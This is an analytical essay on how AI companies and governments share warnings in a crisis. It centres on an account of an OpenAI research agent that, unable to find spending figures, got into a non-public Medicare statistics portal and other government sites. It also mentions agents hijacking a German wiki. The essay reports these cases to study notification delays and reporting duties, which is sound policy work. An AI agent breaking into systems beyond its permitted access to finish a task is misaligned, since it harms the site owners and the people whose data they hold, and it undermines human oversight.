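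Some people would rather impose duties than rely on relationships. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too wealthy for fines to work. Officials could also spend their time preparing to contain deployed AI systems. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues tentatively rate containment as stopping more crises than mobilizing institutions would. But officials can hardly plan how to contain a company's model without getting to know some of the people who run it.

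### The links that already exist

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The agreement gives safety staff at rival companies an approved reason to talk, and it still applies if one of them resigns. Most of what they share is confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether the agreement has sped up any warnings.

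Governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models, which puts the institutes' staff in regular contact with developers. Britain and the United States announced theirs in 2023, and Australia followed in November 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) planned for the Australian institute to monitor and test AI and help people share information about its risks and harms. Seven months after Australia's announcement, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

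### Why Australia heard so late

The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used internally. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into the non-public part of a portal for Medicare statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the effect on privacy minor, since the agent did not seem to have taken any personal details.

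Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament, to reconstruct what happened next:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to discovery | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 days | OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach |
| Discovery to first email | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days | OpenAI wanted more facts |
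| First email to the prime minister's office | September 10 to 19 | 9 days | The email went to a public inbox, and officials were slow to pass it on |

A friend in the Australian government could not have helped OpenAI shorten the first stage, because nobody at the company knew about the breach. Better monitoring might have shortened it. OpenAI now spends more than $500,000 a day using its models to search old records for similar incidents. It also took a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face in July, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

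The second stage was mostly a choice. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting anyone. He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to share partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon had an interest in making the delay sound like caution, and an earlier incident gives some reason to doubt his explanation. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until after Reuters reported it, although some employees had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026).

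OpenAI had contacts in the Australian government, so staff who wanted to reach a senior official could have asked a colleague how to do so. In May 2025, an official wrote that he and a colleague would like to meet Kwon, according to emails released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, though the emails don't show whether they met. That December, OpenAI (2025) launched a national program to support AI infrastructure and training in Australia. Its staff sent officials draft press releases and a schedule for the announcement, according to emails from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026).

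Altman met Richard Marles, then the acting prime minister, in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). We don't know whether Altman knew about the breach at the time. If he did, this is a clear case of an existing relationship going unused. Otherwise, OpenAI's staff had failed to tell the person best placed to pass on the news.

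The lack of an existing relationship may explain part of the third stage. OpenAI's security team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. OpenAI's known contacts dealt with policy and publicity, but the people who needed to talk worked in cybersecurity. The wildfire studies suggest that contacts between people who share a task would probably have helped more.

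Most of the nine days passed after Services Australia read the email. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, but the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute did not hear of it for another four days. A contact at the institute, or a rule requiring agencies to report AI incidents to it, could have saved much of that time without any help from OpenAI.

Albanese eventually complained to Altman by phone and made the breach public on September 24. He called the delay and how OpenAI had given notice unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologized five days later and acknowledged that its models had also accessed sites linked to three other public bodies (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026).

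### Would a legal duty have worked better?

Australia had no general requirement for AI companies to report incidents like this one. In its earlier plans for data breaches, Services Australia acknowledged that it couldn't force outside companies to share information, even when a breach affected its own credentials (iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*).

If the law had required a first notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to send one by August 15, which was 26 days before it did. A law that let companies finish investigating first would have changed little. The definition of an incident would also matter. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare about its agents' activity until September 24, because it thought the activity fell below its own threshold for disclosure.

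In late September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) described mandatory reporting as only a possibility. On November 10, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and another was to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses (Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026)). The government also plans a new regulator (Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026)) and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

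A duty to report would probably have saved more time than another contact, but it would still depend partly on the company's honesty. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email. A regulator can't punish a company for hiding an incident that nobody else discovers, which is a good reason to protect those who come forward. The breach was fairly minor, so this case may not show how long a company would wait in an emergency.

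### The legal risk of talking to rivals

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed with the essay on the day it appeared.

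The plaintiffs also cite a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs' claims are only allegations, and executives can publicly agree that the industry should slow down without promising one another to do it.

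The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together, not to a company slowing down on its own, lobbying for regulation or asking for an antitrust exemption. A call to warn a competitor that a model has escaped is therefore much easier to defend than a call about when to release the next model. But people who know each other well may move from one subject to the other. If two executives have dinner to build trust for an emergency, a lawyer could later present the dinner as where they made a deal.

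Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. A waiver may be hard to get, since President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation. Without one, companies can reduce the risk by agreeing in advance which safety subjects their staff may discuss and by keeping records. These precautions make a formal channel between companies safer than a private friendship, though perhaps less frank.

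### How an AI crisis would differ from earlier ones

The table compares a likely AI crisis with the earlier cases and gives the effect of each difference on the argument for building ties early:

| Feature | Earlier cases | AI crisis | Argument for early ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Officials often had a weekend or several days | An agent can do damage in hours, and may finish before anyone notices | Stronger after discovery, but irrelevant before it |
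| Rivalry | Fire crews and most central bankers wanted to help one another | Companies compete for customers, and governments for power | Weaker |
| Secrecy | Disaster responders could see much of the damage for themselves | One company may hold nearly all the evidence | Weaker |
| Number of parties | A few governors in 2008, but hundreds of organizations after September 11 | A few leading developers, but a very large number of possible victims | Stronger among developers, weaker for victims |
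| Shared interest | Everyone wanted the fire out | Officials want early notice, while a company may fear lawsuits or penalties | Weaker, unless the danger clearly threatens both |

Speed is a weaker argument for forming relationships before a crisis than its supporters often assume. The Medicare breach took about an hour, and the contacts that followed took months. Sending the message was the quick part, as it was on the Moscow–Washington hotline in 1967. Knowing whom to call saves time only after someone has noticed the problem and has permission to talk about it.

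Secrecy can also lead a sincere friend to mislead someone unknowingly, as Bolshakov may have done in 1962. A policy adviser at an AI company could honestly tell a regulator that nothing is wrong when only the security team knows about an incident. Regulators would do better to know people on both the policy and security teams.

The number of parties limits how much personal contacts can help. The four companies in the antitrust suit form only six pairs, so their heads of safety could easily all know one another. But OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. Connecting each of the four companies with 100 such organizations would take at least 400 introductions, and nobody could have known beforehand which 100 to choose. Most victims therefore need a published address that somebody reads at night.

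Even after OpenAI gave notice, its interests and the government's differed. Australian officials worried in their messages that the company would announce the breach before they were ready to. Firefighters and evacuation planners may disagree about methods, but they seldom have to worry that the other will go public first. The evidence from disasters would apply best to a crisis in which the developer has lost control of its model and wants outside help as much as the government wants to give it.

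### How quickly contacts disappear

Suppose one person at an AI company and one at a government institute know each other well, and each has a 20 percent chance of leaving their post in any year. If their departures are independent, both will still be there after three years with probability

0.8³ × 0.8³ = 0.8⁶ = 26 percent.

If 20 percent of the people on each side leave each year, 64 percent of pairs would remain intact after one year, and fewer than half after about 19 months. The 20 percent rate is an assumption, not a measurement from AI companies or government institutes. After three years, 53 percent of pairs would remain intact if the rate were 10 percent, and 12 percent if it were 30 percent.

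Building ties early is therefore of limited use unless people keep renewing them. An institute that wanted to maintain 100 such pairs would need to make about 36 new introductions a year. Waiting until the year before the crisis would take fewer introductions, but nobody knows when the crisis will come.

Adding deputies or arranging proper handovers improves the odds considerably:

| Arrangement | Chance that a link remains after three years |
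|---|---|
| One person on each side | 26% |
| Two separate pairs, such as the directors and their deputies | 46% |
| Two people on each side, who all know one another | 58% |
| Three people on each side, who all know one another | 78% |
| One person on each side, with three in four leavers introducing a successor | 74% |

For two people on each side, the chance that at least one of them stays for three years is 1 − (1 − 0.512)², or 76 percent. The link survives only if someone remains on both sides, which has a probability of 0.76², or 58 percent. In the last row, a departure breaks the link only when the person leaving doesn't introduce a successor, so the yearly loss on each side falls from 20 to 5 percent. Having one person on each side who hands over properly preserves the link almost as well as adding two contacts on each side, and takes much less of everyone's time. The calculation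 favors handovers, however, because it treats a newly introduced successor as equal to an old colleague.

It also assumes that people leave independently, which is often wrong. Three of the four directors who fired Altman left OpenAI's board together, and a new president replaces many senior American officials within months. If a director and deputy always left at the same time, having both as contacts would be no better than having one. A company is safer with contacts in several agencies, including career staff who stay on when a government changes.

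A safety researcher who moves from a government institute to an AI company may still be useful as a broker between the two. But the researcher can no longer speak for the institute, and the company may forbid them from discussing an incident. A duty desk staffed by the two organizations avoids both problems if each authorizes its staff to report incidents.
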